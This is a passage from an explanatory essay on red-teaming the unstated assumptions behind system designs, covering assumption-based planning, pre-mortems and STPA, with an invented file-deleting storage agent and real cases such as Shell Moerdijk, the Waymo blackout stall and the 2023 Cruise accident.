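The company may well have warning of a legal hold, since its lawyers often know a lawsuit is coming. But suppose adding a check for holds to the agent would take 45 days (an invented figure). A file the agent deleted on the day of the warning could disappear from the recycle bin 15 days before the check was ready. The company therefore needs to build the check now or have the pause ready.

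Dewar and colleagues would want different people for different steps. Listing the assumptions takes detailed knowledge of the organisation, but they think outsiders may be better at imagining what could change.

### Plausibility or probability

Many risk assessments rank dangers by probability times loss. The table below does this for the storage agent over one year, with invented numbers.

| Assumption | Chance that it fails | Loss if it fails | Chance × loss |
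|---|---|---|---|
| Owners who need a file answer in time | 0.9 | $2,000 | $1,800 |
| A restore works when the store is nearly full | 0.2 | $5,000 | $1,000 |
| No deleted file is under a legal hold | 0.001 | $500,000 | $500 |

If the company has time to deal with only two assumptions, it will ignore legal holds. But the ranking depends heavily on the probability of 0.001, which is a guess. At 0.0036, legal holds would tie for first place, and few people could tell a 1 in 1,000 chance from a 1 in 280 chance. With the plausibility test, someone only has to judge whether the company could face a lawsuit within the year, and legal holds stay on the list because it could.

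Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT who developed STPA, argues against early probability estimates in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (2015). She gives the example of the lithium-ion batteries on the Boeing 787. The assumed rate of trouble was one event in ten million flight hours, but two occurred in the first 52,000, nearly 400 times the assumed rate. Leveson also notes that when people can't think of a way for something to happen, they tend to treat it as very unlikely or impossible. This is a serious problem for assumption red teaming, because nobody has yet thought about how an unstated assumption might fail.

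Leveson accepts that it is reasonable to object that "plausible" is just a vague estimate of probability, but replies that sorting events into possible and impossible leaves less room for error than putting a number on each. However, Leveson also allows engineers to ignore meteorites hitting aircraft, which is possible, so some threshold remains. The plausibility test also doesn't rank assumptions, and a cautious team could end up with hundreds of them. Dewar and colleagues do use importance times probability to shorten a list that has grown too long, preferably with the organisation's leaders involved.

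The two approaches can therefore work together. Plausibility is the better test for choosing which assumptions to monitor, since monitoring usually costs the company little. Probability and loss help the company decide which protections to pay for.

### Monitoring the assumptions behind a safety design

Leveson adapted the RAND method to industrial safety. Companies have long looked for leading indicators, which are measurements that give warning of an accident. In the chemical industry these are often general measures such as the number of leaks or the backlog of repairs. Leveson proposes monitoring the specific assumptions that made engineers think a system was safe, to find any that were wrong from the start and to notice when others stop being true.

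Leveson draws heavily on Dewar and credits RAND with the basic idea and some of the terms. In Dewar's book a signpost shows that an assumption is "broken or dangerously weak", and Leveson defines a leading indicator with the same words. The two approaches differ in two main ways. First, Leveson keeps the word "signpost" for changes that engineers can foresee, such as new construction, and adds regular assumption checks to catch changes that nobody planned. Second, Leveson gets the assumptions from engineering records and a hazard analysis of the system, while the RAND team read plans and interviewed planners.

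For every indicator, the engineers record the assumption behind it, how and when to check that assumption, and what to do if it has failed. Leveson illustrates the approach with TCAS, a device that warns pilots of possible midair collisions. Its designers assumed that for 20 years there would never be more than 24 aircraft within five nautical miles. Many of the device's calculations depend on that limit, so somebody has to keep track of air traffic. The designers also assumed that airlines would train pilots to obey TCAS over conflicting instructions from an air traffic controller. When two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, one airline had gone a long time without giving its pilots this training, and apparently nobody was checking.

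An explosion at a Shell chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, shows how an assumption can stay in use after the evidence for it no longer applies. On 3 June 2014, workers had just replaced the catalyst in a reactor and were warming the reactor with a liquid called ethylbenzene, as the plant had done many times. According to *Explosions at Shell Moerdijk*, a summary from KIVI, the Dutch engineers' institute, the belief that this was safe came from a 1977 test at 130°C with the catalyst used at the time. The plant had since changed in several ways, and its improved catalyst did react with ethylbenzene.

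Shell had a testing programme for runaway reactions, but it left out this combination because the company considered the liquid inert, Shell safety engineer Marion den Hollander explained in a talk reported in KIVI's *Boom what happened*. As a result, the programme lacked the test that could have disproved this assumption. One lesson Den Hollander drew was that design teams should let outsiders help review their experiments.

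According to Leveson's *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident*, the liquid did not reach all of the catalyst, and heat built up in the dry zones until the reaction ran out of control and produced gas. A protection system then closed to keep liquid out of the flare, where the plant burns off waste gas, and trapped the gas inside. The reactor exploded, and debris landed up to 800 metres away. Every physical safety control had worked as designed until the explosion.

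Leveson's paper on indicators appeared three months before the Dutch Safety Board's official investigation report, *Explosies MSPO2 Shell Moerdijk* (2015), but Leveson's method fits the case well. The assumption is that ethylbenzene does not react with the catalyst. The signpost is a new type of catalyst, and the planned response is to repeat the 1977 test before the next start-up. This is easy to see in hindsight, but at the time someone would have had to know that the plant's safety still depended on a 37-year-old experiment.

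Moerdijk also shows a weakness of the RAND method. If an assumption can fail in *M* ways, there are 2ᴹ − 1 possible combinations of failures, so ten ways give 1,023. Dewar and colleagues recommend considering each way separately, and combinations only when there is a clear reason to. If a reviewer at Moerdijk had asked only what would happen if the liquid reacted with the catalyst, a reasonable answer would have been that the flowing liquid would carry the heat away, as it did where the catalyst was wet. The reaction became dangerous in combination with the dry zones.

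### An assumption that fails for a whole fleet

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected up to 130,000 customers, according to Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Traffic lights went out across a third of the city. Waymo's robotaxis stopped in the street and blocked intersections. Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025) reports that the company suspended its service until Sunday evening.

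The cars' designers had thought of broken traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask for confirmation before they go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

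The unstated assumption seems to have been that only a few cars would need an answer at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 cars each have a 1% chance of asking for help in a given minute, and that the company can answer 25 requests a minute. If the cars' problems are independent, about ten requests arrive per minute, with a standard deviation of about three, and the company almost never falls behind. If a power cut raises every car's chance to 10%, about 100 requests arrive in the first minute and about 75 wait.

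Testing one car at a time would not reveal this problem, because a lone car at a dark signal gets its answer immediately. Self-driving cars generally stop when they are unsure, as Fortune (2025) notes in an article that quotes the safety researcher Philip Koopman. One stopped car is usually a minor nuisance, but a fleet of them can block a city's streets.

This explanation comes from Waymo, and much of the news coverage repeats it. The 7,000 figure counts successful crossings, so it doesn't show how many cars got stuck or for how long.

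Waymo's response resembles steps four and five. Smart Cities Dive reports that the company directed its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. It also began updating the cars' software with more information about regional power cuts, which adds a missing factor to their world model. The number of cars sending the same query at the same time would be a useful signpost.

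The storage agent could have the same problem. If its maker sold it to 500 companies and a large email provider started treating its messages as spam, owners at many of those companies would stop replying in the same week. The agents would take their silence as permission to delete.

### Evidence beyond case studies

Dewar and colleagues write that nothing done in the short term can prove that a planning method works, and that even following a plan for years would not help without a competing plan for comparison. They instead ask whether planners find the method useful, and call it a success because parts of the Army had adopted it. Dewar adds that a typical application finds at least one or two implicit assumptions that are load-bearing and vulnerable. In late 2000, for example, the method revealed that a manufacturer's plans assumed the economic boom would continue. The market turned before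 the company had fully considered a downturn, so it was less surprised but not well prepared. These reports come from the method's developers, who do not say how many assumptions it missed.

Leveson reports that researchers tried a related method, EWaSAP, at a drinking-water plant and identified 43 warning signs. The staff already used six of them, and managers adopted 14 into the plant's safety system. This is mostly grade-one evidence, since it shows that the method produced a longer list. The adoption of 14 signs suggests that the staff found them useful, but another group might have found just as many in the same time without the method.

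An early version of Leveson's approach identified 250 risks in a new safety organisation at NASA. That is manageable compared with the 600 measurements a month that the Space Shuttle programme was collecting before it lost Columbia in 2003, none of which helped to predict the accident. This is evidence that the approach is practical, but it doesn't show that the approach finds the right risks. Leveson describes similar experience with TCAS as anecdotal and asks for more careful evaluation. Eleven years later, Leveson's *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) still presents assumption-based indicators as a proposal.

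None of these trials had a control group or a known flaw for the analysts to find. Assessors could use the Moerdijk accident for a blind test. They could recruit two teams of chemical engineers who had never heard of the accident, teach only one team the method, and give both teams the start-up procedure as it stood before 2014. They could then record whether each team asked when anyone had last tested the catalyst with ethylbenzene, and how many false alarms each team raised.

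## Pre-mortems

Assumption-based planning starts from the text of a plan and identifies what must be true for the plan to succeed. In a pre-mortem, participants are instead told that the plan has failed and have to work backward to explain why. Each explanation points to something the plan relied on. For example, if someone writes that a file's owner had left the company, the plan relied on every file having an owner who reads email.

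Pre-mortems are popular, but little research has tested them. A Google search for the exercise returned 278,000 results in March 2018. Dickinson (2018), in *Team Performance and Reducing Risk*, described five empirical studies from the previous decade and judged that they made up most of the research.

### Klein's procedure

The psychologist Gary Klein brought the method to a wide audience in a short magazine article. Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, describes a typical session:

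1. The team hears a briefing on the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. For a few minutes everyone works alone, writing down every reason they can think of for the failure. They should include the things they would normally keep quiet about for fear of being impolitic.
4. Each person in turn, starting with the project manager, reads out one reason. The group keeps going round until it has recorded them all.
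5. After the session, the project manager goes through the list and looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

In 2017, the Energy Facility Contractors Group (EFCOG), whose members run sites for the US Department of Energy, published a more detailed version, *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification*. The silent writing can last 20 minutes, and the facilitator moves on when fewer than a fifth of the team are still writing. The silence keeps the most vocal people from steering the others, as they tend to in ordinary brainstorming. People then read out one reason at a time so that the first speaker doesn't use up everyone's ideas. The team works out a response to each risk, and each member can put sticky notes on the three risks that worry them most. The session takes about three hours. EFCOG recommends holding it early in a project, when naming a risk sounds less like criticism of a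 colleague.

EFCOG also suggests inviting a "wild card", an experienced person with no direct connection to the project. This matters more for assumption red teaming than for ordinary project management, because the planners who give the opening briefing will describe the environment in terms of their own world model. For example, someone who has heard only the storage agent's six lines has no particular reason to think of lawyers.

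### Making dissent acceptable

One of the two usual reasons for expecting a pre-mortem to work is social. People who see a flaw in a plan often keep quiet because pointing it out looks disloyal. In a pre-mortem, the leader tells the group to assume the plan has failed, so finding flaws becomes the task and a person who finds a good one looks clever. Everyone is looking for flaws, so nobody has to object alone as a devil's advocate does.

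Klein describes a pre-mortem on software for military planners of air campaigns. One team member, who had been silent through a long kickoff meeting, pointed out that one of the algorithms would not fit easily on some of the laptops used in the field and would take hours to run on them. It turned out that the algorithm's developers had already built a much faster shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it.

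McDermott (2023) recalls a class Klein taught at a 2022 conference. Klein gave the audience time to read the workshop's agenda and asked for questions or comments. McDermott had noticed oddities in the order of events, but nobody spoke, and this silence turned out to be part of the lesson.

In the software case, one participant already knew about the laptops and another knew about the shortcut, and the pre-mortem got them to say so. Many unstated assumptions may be of this kind. People at Uber, for example, knew that pedestrians jaywalk. But making dissent safe doesn't help uncover a factor that no participant has heard of.

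Miller and Rosenblum (2017), writing about national security, warn that news of a pre-mortem may leak and undermine support for a strategy, and that participants may use the exercise to water down a plan until it has little risk and little benefit. They have therefore held theirs quietly, in a trusted group, with no written record. That probably makes people more candid, but it also prevents anyone from checking afterwards whether the group foresaw what went wrong.

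### Certainty and the 30% claim

The other reason is psychological. Someone told that the plan *did* go wrong has to explain why, while someone asked what *might* go wrong can answer that nothing much will. Imagining that a future event has already happened and looking back on it is called prospective hindsight, and Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington studied its effect in 1989.

Klein writes that they found prospective hindsight "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". This sentence is the source of a common claim about pre-mortems. For example, EFCOG, which attaches Klein's article to its guide, tells facilitators that the technique raises the ability to identify risks by up to 30%.

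In *The premortem*, Collins points out a gap between Klein's sentence and the research behind it. By Collins's account, people who imagined that an event had certainly occurred gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might occur. Mitchell and colleagues did not assess the quality of those reasons, so the figure does not support the word "correctly" in Klein's sentence. A reason for a failure can be correct only if the failure happens and somebody finds out why. The increase in the number of reasons is grade-one evidence.

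A pre-mortem both makes the failure certain and has participants look back on it from a later date. Collins attributes the gain to certainty, but looking back may also help. In *Prototypical prospection*, Kane, Van Boven and McGraw (2012) asked 56 students to imagine meeting three homeless people, either during the past year or during the next one. Students who looked ahead rated the three people as more alike (4.4 against 3.6 on a seven-point scale) and as closer to the average homeless person. The same thing happened with ordering pizza. If looking ahead brings the typical case to mind, looking back might help people think of the untypical conditions that designers tend to leave out. The result may not carry over to pre-mortems, because Kane and colleagues deliberately chose familiar events so that participants had real memories to draw on, and nobody has memories of an invented failure.

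### Effects on confidence

The best-known experiment on the full method is by Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins (2010). They gave 178 university students a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu epidemic and assigned each student to one of five conditions, which Dickinson lists as a pre-mortem, a list of pros and cons, a list of cons only, a critique and a control. The pre-mortem lowered confidence in the plan the most, by about twice as much as either list, according to Collins. The students then proposed solutions, and confidence rose again, with the largest rise in the pre-mortem group.

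In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott tested the pre-mortem on a smaller plan. An email from a university's IT department warned of a possible security breach and gave students five days to change their passwords. Of 53 students, some imagined that the plan had failed completely, some that it had succeeded completely, and the rest did an unrelated task. Confidence fell more among those who imagined failure than in the other two groups. In a second experiment, with 43 students, it made no significant difference whether people did the pre-mortem alone or in a group.

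Both results are grade two. Since planners are often overconfident, the drop in confidence may well be an improvement. But in each experiment all the students judged the same plan, so neither experiment can show whether confidence falls further for bad plans than for good ones.

A pre-mortem can lower a team's confidence without uncovering an unstated assumption. Suppose a team's confidence in the storage agent drops from 80 to 50 out of 100 because everyone has pictured colleagues complaining about lost files. The team now has a more realistic view of the agent, but the agent's world model still lacks legal holds. If the team then adds a few reminder emails and its confidence climbs back to 75, it may be worse off than before because it believes it has dealt with the problem.

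### Do pre-mortems find what planners missed?

Two laboratory experiments compared the pre-mortem with a similar exercise in which people imagine the worst case. In the first, 72 people evaluated their own group's plan for an engineering task, and the two exercises produced about the same number of reasons and solutions. In the second, 82 people evaluated a complex and unfamiliar plan, and the pre-mortem produced more reasons. These grade-one results conflict on whether the pre-mortem produces more reasons. In both experiments, however, the two exercises brought out different kinds of reasons, so a red team with enough time could run both.

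Dickinson reports that Trotman, Simnett and Khalifa (2009) tested the method on fraud with 111 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms, and that the pre-mortem did better than brainstorming on both the number and the quality of the risks identified. Quality ratings add information that a count lacks, but a risk can be rated highly without being real.

Gallop and colleagues came closest to a blind test. *How to Catch a Black Swan*, Gallop's dissertation on the same question, starts from the point that "risks that are unidentified are implicitly assumed and unmanaged", which is very close to the definition of an unstated assumption. The researchers randomly divided 101 experienced programme managers and engineers from government and the defence industry into teams of four to six, and trained each team in either brainstorming or the pre-mortem. Every team then had 45 minutes with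 the same plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously used only a contact fuse.

The plan came from a real project that had run into serious risks its planners missed. A panel of senior faculty scored each team's risks for creativity and plausibility without knowing which technique the team had used. They also checked which risks matched those from the real project. According to Collins, the pre-mortem teams produced more risks that were both creative and plausible, proposed better changes to the plan, and were more successful at identifying the risks the original planners had missed.

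This is grade-three evidence, and the flaw came from a real incident, as it should, but there was only one scenario. In teams of that size, 101 people make 17 to 25 teams, so each technique had only about ten. Some participants may have known the torpedo's history, although random assignment should have spread them across both groups. We also can't judge false alarms from a higher number of good risks alone, because we would need to know how many poor ones came with them.

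A similar test for AI would not be hard to build. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) describes a survey with 24 scenarios about an invented AI tool, two for each of 12 ways such a tool can fail. Some participants read only how people would use the tool, then described something that could "go wrong". This is the ordinary forward-looking question, so the survey is not a pre-mortem. But the researchers had written a specific failure for each scenario, which these participants did not see. If another group were told that the tool *had* failed, the researchers could count how often people given each wording identified the hidden failure.

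Project records give a rough idea of how much a pre-mortem misses. EFCOG reviewed 39 pre-mortems held over almost eight years at the Savannah River Site, a US nuclear facility. They identified 1,232 risks, about 32 each. Projects there also review their activities one by one later, using guide lists. Of the 425 risks in the projects' official registers, 313 (74%) came from the pre-mortems and 112 from the later reviews.

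EFCOG reads this as a success, and it is a good result for half a day's work. But the count leaves out risks that both methods missed, so the 74% is not a detection rate. The pre-mortems missed at least a quarter of the risks that the teams eventually considered worth registering. The risks found later were serious, moderate and minor in about the same proportions as those the pre-mortems found. EFCOG suggests that the later reviews caught these because the teams knew more by then or because the guide lists helped. There was no comparison group, so these figures are grade one.

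Miller, who led a red team that reviewed military concepts for the Pentagon from 2002 to 2007, reports that in a couple of dozen reviews the team always learned something new from a pre-mortem. This is hard to interpret without knowing how much the team would have learned from three more hours of any other kind of discussion.

### Army cadets in the field

*Premortem light* (2016) describes an experiment that measured how teams performed after a pre-mortem. Cadets in the US Army's officer training programme at Michigan Tech worked in small teams on six unfamiliar field challenges. Each team used a short version of the pre-mortem for half the challenges and its usual way of checking a plan for the other half. With the pre-mortem, the teams made better plans, got stuck on one idea less often and made fewer errors, and they took no longer to complete the challenges. The 2016 paper reports 48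 cadets, and a fuller analysis a year later reports 52.

This result is the closest that research on pre-mortems comes to grade four, because errors on a challenge course are small but real losses. They are still very different from accidents on real projects. A cadet can see the whole course and the consequences of a mistake appear within minutes, whereas a company that leaves legal holds out of a world model may not find out for a year. The result also doesn't show how the exercise helped. Teams that were less fixed on their first idea may have carried out their plans more flexibly without finding anything missing from them.

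### Blaming the weather

Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2022), in *Problems with Premortems*, found a side effect of pre-mortems in three experiments and a pilot with 2,345 participants in total. People predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves health goals, or estimated how many anagrams they would solve. Some then imagined that they had done badly and listed at least two reasons. Depending on the experiment, others imagined doing well, imagined an outcome without being told whether it was good or bad, or were given no such task.

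The pre-mortem reduced confidence, especially compared with imagining success. It also led people to put more blame on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, and less on their own skill or effort.

Looking outward for causes could be an advantage when searching for unmodelled factors, because those factors lie in the environment. If a delivery robot's world model has no variable for rain, "It rained" is a good answer. "We were unlucky" is useless because it gives a designer nothing to add to the model and a tester nothing to vary.

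The greater danger is that a team will treat an outside cause as an excuse. The people who built the storage agent could not control a court case, but they did decide to let the agent delete files without asking the legal department. A team that writes down "we got sued" and moves on has found the missing factor but dismissed it as bad luck. To guard against this, a facilitator can follow up every outside cause with two questions: which part of the world model should have represented it, and how could the agent have found out about it in time?

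It is also uncertain how far the effect applies to a red team. Gandhi and colleagues asked people to explain their own failures, and blaming an outside cause such as the weather protects a person's self-image. An agent's designers would also be explaining their own failures, but outside challengers would not, and they might well err in the other direction by blaming the designers for everything.

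Another of their results may matter more, because a team that becomes less confident but checks nothing still holds all the same assumptions. Participants had a chance to improve their results, for example by doing research or revising a prediction, but those who had done a pre-mortem were no more likely to do so. The evidence is mixed, since Dickinson describes a 2017 study of 187 undergraduates in which teams that used a pre-mortem did take steps to improve their results.

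### A pre-mortem on the storage agent

The leader's announcement in step two can be vague or specific. EFCOG's script is deliberately vague. It describes a project that is far over budget and very late, where "lawsuits are flying" and team members are so ashamed that they avoid eye contact in the street. For the storage agent, a vague announcement might be "It is a year from now, and the agent has been a disaster."

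A specific statement might be: "It is 3 March next year. A manager urgently needs a file that no longer exists. The agent deleted it in November, and every step it took was correct according to its six lines."

The table gives some explanations that each statement could plausibly produce. They are invented, as is the agent.

| Statement | Explanation | Assumption it points to |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | Staff got tired of the emails and filtered them out | Owners read what the agent sends |
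| Vague | The supplier doubled its price | Running the agent costs less than buying more storage |
| Vague | The only person who understood the agent resigned | Somebody will maintain it |
| Vague | A bug made it delete new files | The code does what the six lines describe |
| Specific | The owner was on six months' parental leave | An owner who needs a file answers within seven days |
| Specific | The manager was not the owner and never got an email | Only the owner needs a file |
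| Specific | The company uses the file once a year, for its tax return | Nobody needs a file that has gone unopened for 180 days |
| Specific | Another program read the file every night without changing its last-opened date | Every use of a file updates the date |
| Specific | The lawyers had told staff to keep it | No file that the agent deletes is under a legal hold |

The vague statement brings out worries about money, staff and software quality. Most of these are real risks, but they would apply to almost any new system. The specific statement rules them out by stipulating that the agent worked as designed. That leaves a mismatch between the six lines and the company, which is what assumption red teaming looks for. Challengers can then ask whether each assumption in the right-hand column is load-bearing and vulnerable.

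A specific statement covers only one kind of failure. Nobody explaining a missing file will mention that owners might reply "keep" to every email until the store fills up. A team would need a separate statement for that, such as "The store is full, although the agent has run correctly every night."

A statement can also be too specific. "A judge has fined the company for destroying evidence" would make almost anyone think of legal holds, but only because its writer had already thought of them. It could still help people work out how a held file might be destroyed even after the company has added a check, for instance because the legal department's list was out of date.

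Even with a well-chosen statement, the participants will produce the last row of the table only if one of them knows that companies sometimes have to preserve files. The facilitator can therefore choose as wild cards the people who would hear about the failure first. For a permanently lost file, those are the help desk and, eventually, the legal department.

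## STPA: looking for the false beliefs behind unsafe actions

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) gives analysts a fixed series of questions, whereas a pre-mortem depends on what its participants happen to think of. Analysts draw a diagram of everything in a system that gives commands. Then they ask when each command would be dangerous, and why anyone or anything would give it then. Often the reason is a false belief. The storage agent, for example, deletes a file because it believes, based on its data, that nobody wants it, when the company's lawyers do.

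In STPA, a controller is a person, organisation or machine that gives commands. Every controller has a process model, which is its beliefs about the state of what it controls. According to the STPA Handbook (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a process model can also include beliefs about the environment and other controllers. In software, a belief may be just a stored value. The storage agent's process model includes its six lines and the dates and file sizes it reads each night. Analysts who ask how those beliefs could become false are already looking for unstated assumptions.

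### Accidents in which nothing breaks

STPA is based on an account of accidents called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). In STAMP, safety means keeping a system within certain limits, and an accident happens when the controls that should keep it there are inadequate. Many older hazard analyses instead trace accidents to parts that fail and the chain of events that follows. In STAMP, controls can be inadequate because a part broke, but also because parts that all work as designed combine badly, as the safety controls at Moerdijk did.

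Leveson and Thomas describe a car rental company in Washington State that installed an anti-theft device in its cars, which disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off. Parked cars on the state's ferries move with their engines off, so the device disabled the rental cars, and they blocked the ferries until enough tow trucks arrived. Nothing was broken, but the device's designers had apparently assumed that only a thief would move a car without starting it.

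The loss of the Mars Polar Lander involved a false belief in its software that the spacecraft had landed. The spacecraft had to shut down its descent engines as soon as it landed, and very sensitive sensors on its legs reported the landing. These sensors also produced false signals when the legs unfolded. The false signals were expected, but the software requirements didn't mention them, perhaps because the software wasn't supposed to be running at that point. The software engineers had it start early to even out the load on the processor. The software treated the false signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

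### Steps one and two: losses, hazards and the diagram

In step one, the stakeholders decide which losses they want to prevent. A loss can be anything they find unacceptable, from a death to a leak of private data. The analysts then define hazards, which are states of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. Hazards should be things the designers can influence. Engineers at a nuclear plant can't control the wind, for example, but they can control whether the plant releases radioactive material. Leveson and Thomas recommend listing no more than about ten hazards. They also recommend describing them in general terms, because naming a specific cause this early makes it easy to overlook others.

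For the storage agent, one loss might be that the company loses information it is legally required to keep. The hazard is that nobody can recover a file containing such information. Reversing the hazard gives the safety constraint that the company must always be able to recover such a file.

Analysts can find a missing factor early in this step because they ask people what they stand to lose before looking at how the agent works. The legal department would probably mention losing evidence, but someone first has to recognize that department as a stakeholder in a program that tidies up old files.

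Step two is to draw the control structure, a diagram with controllers above the things they control, commands running down and feedback running up. The table below describes a simple one for the storage agent.

| Controller | Controls | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal department | Staff | Preserve certain files | Confirmations from staff |
| IT manager | Storage agent | Change the 180-day limit, pause the agent | Nightly report on free space |
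| Storage agent | File store | Delete a file | Free space, file sizes, last-opened dates |

The agent also exchanges emails with owners, but it has no authority over them, so the diagram would show these as information.

The table already shows that the legal department tells staff which files to keep but doesn't tell the agent or the IT manager. According to Leveson and Thomas, just drawing the diagram can make such flaws obvious.

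They also suggest a way to find missing feedback. For each of a controller's responsibilities, analysts write down what the controller has to know and where it could learn this. For example, an aircraft's brake controller has to pulse the brakes during a skid, so it has to know when the aircraft is skidding, which it can learn from wheel speeds. The storage agent is responsible for deleting only files that nobody needs, so it has to know whether anyone needs a file, but a last-opened date shows only when somebody last opened it.

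### Step three: four ways a command can be unsafe

An unsafe control action is a command, given or withheld, that will lead to a hazard in a particular context and worst-case environment. The table applies the four types to the storage agent. The first row involves another hazard, a full store.

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Not giving the command is unsafe | The agent deletes nothing while the store is too full for staff to save their work |
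| Giving the command is unsafe | The agent deletes a file while the file is under a legal hold |
| The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent deletes a file before the owner's seven days are over |
| The command lasts too long or stops too soon | A clean-up run continues after the store has enough free space |

The fourth type applies only to commands that have a duration. A single deletion has none, but a clean-up run does.

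Leveson and Thomas state that these four types are provably complete. Four commands therefore give 16 combinations of command and type, and a team can easily check that it has considered them all. It has no such check for the contexts that make a command unsafe. For example, a team might consider "giving the command is unsafe" and write down only "while the owner is on holiday". That combination would count as considered, even though the team had missed the legal hold.

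Two of the handbook's rules make such omissions less likely. One is that the context must describe the real state of the environment, not what the controller believes. "The agent deletes a file while the file is under a legal hold" follows this rule, but "the agent deletes a file that it wrongly treats as unwanted" does not. Without the rule, analysts could borrow the agent's own description of the environment, build every context from file ages, file sizes and owners' replies, and work through all the combinations without coming across a legal hold.

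The second rule is to list an unsafe command even if a safeguard exists. For example, an unsafe deletion goes on the list even if deleted files stay in the recycle bin for 30 days, because in the worst case nobody looks for the file until those 30 days have passed.

### Step four: how a belief becomes false

The last step is to write loss scenarios, which explain why a controller would give an unsafe command. The controller may have broken down, followed a bad rule, or received an unsafe instruction from another controller. The remaining possibility, a false process model, is the most relevant to assumption red teaming.

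The handbook's list of process-model flaws is mainly about feedback. But Leveson and Thomas note in passing that a controller's settings can also reflect mistaken beliefs about how the controlled process behaves, so the process model can be wrong before any feedback arrives. Most of the examples in this table come from their analysis of aircraft brakes.

| Flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| The model is wrong from the start | Engineers tune a controller for a machine that responds faster than the real one |
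| The necessary feedback does not exist | A flight simulator does not show the nose dipping as the aircraft stops, so pilots brake too hard and break the pedals |
| Feedback arrives late | Filtering delays the wheel-speed signal, so the brake controller treats an aircraft that has landed as still flying |
| Feedback is false | A faulty switch reports that the aircraft is in the air |
| Feedback is accurate but misleading | Locked wheels report a speed of zero while the aircraft slides along the runway |
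| The controller misreads or ignores feedback | Wheel speed briefly reaches zero while the anti-skid system is working, and the controller concludes that the aircraft has stopped |

Analysts have to keep asking why until they reach something a designer can change. For example, "the brake controller did not detect that the aircraft had landed" is an unfinished scenario until the analyst adds that the wheels slid on a wet runway and turned too slowly to signal a landing. That explanation identifies what the design relied on.

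The next table does this for the deletion of a file under a legal hold. The first scenario concerns the agent as it is now. The other two could happen after the company gives it access to a list of holds.

| Loss scenario | Assumption behind it | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing tells the agent about holds, so it takes the owner's silence as permission | Nobody except the owner has a claim on a file | The agent must check the legal department's list before it deletes a file |
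| The agent checks a copy of the list made on Sunday, but the hold began on Monday | Holds do not change between copies | The agent must check the current list, and delete nothing if it cannot reach the list |
| The list names an employee who has left, and the file now belongs to that person's successor | The current owner is the person whose files the lawyers want to keep | The store must record previous owners, and the agent must check all of them |

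The third scenario is a side effect of a repair from the assumption-based plan. The repair assigns new owners to the files of people who leave, so those files are no longer linked to the names on the lawyers' list.

STPA has a second kind of scenario, in which a hazard arises without an unsafe command. Suppose the agent deletes a file on 1 March, when nobody has any reason to keep it, and a legal hold begins on 10 March. The command was safe when the agent gave it, but the recycle bin still destroys the file at the end of the month. The company therefore also needs a way to apply holds to files already in the bin.

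### The Cruise accident of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath. Cruise (2024) later gave California's utilities regulator a partly redacted technical analysis of the accident by Exponent, an engineering consulting firm.

The woman was crossing against the signal when a human-driven Nissan in the next lane hit her and threw her into the taxi's path. The taxi hit her at 18.6 mph and stopped 1.78 seconds later. A twentieth of a second after stopping, it started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

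Cruise's software could respond to a collision by making an emergency stop or by moving the car out of traffic, depending partly on where the impact had occurred. It inferred the location of the impact from tracking data recorded just before the collision, when the lidar (laser sensors) could detect only the woman's raised leg. Koopman (2024) explains in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the car itself blocked much of the sensors' view of the area close to it. The software located her at the side of the car instead of in front, classed the collision as a side impact, and chose to pull over.

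The second false belief came from the taxi's map, which mislabelled the edge of the outermost lane. The taxi was already in that lane, where the manoeuvre was supposed to end, so it did not need to move. But the software did not accept the location as a stopping place. Exponent named the misjudged impact as the root cause of the movement and the map as a contributing factor. It found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the accident.

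In STPA's terms, the unsafe control action was that the taxi started to pull over while a person was under it. Several of the flaws in the table of aircraft examples occurred within nine seconds:

- The map was wrong from the start.
- The tracking data were misleading.
- The software made no use of some good evidence. A camera on the left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them.
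- Other feedback came late. Her body resisted the car's movement, and one wheel began to turn out of step with the rest. This triggered a stop 5.8 seconds after the impact, and the car came to rest three seconds later.

The taxi stopped because of its wheels and never detected that someone was trapped. Koopman notes that it might have dragged her up to 100 feet if it hadn't stopped when it did.

A second controller, Cruise's remote assistants in Arizona, also had an out-of-date picture. By the time they connected to the car, it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that the car should have needed at least their permission before moving, since it had recently tracked a pedestrian and then lost her. He also argues that maps will always contain errors, so a car has to remain safe when its map is wrong. On 7 November 2023 Cruise filed a safety recall. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, says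 the recall concerned cars that might try to pull over after a collision when they should stay where they were.

STPA might have caught this in advance, even though some of Cruise's staff considered it "unrealistic" to expect the car to track a pedestrian through such a collision, and Koopman quotes the phrase "insane hypothetical". An analyst using STPA would have asked when it is dangerous for a car to pull over after a collision, without needing to imagine the hit-and-run. "When someone is under it" is a fairly natural answer, but it is much easier to give after the accident, and only a blind test could show whether analysts would have given it before.

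### Whose beliefs are false? Applications to AI

The storage agent and the Cruise taxi themselves had false beliefs, but in STPA analyses of AI systems, many of the false beliefs belong to the people and organisations around the AI.

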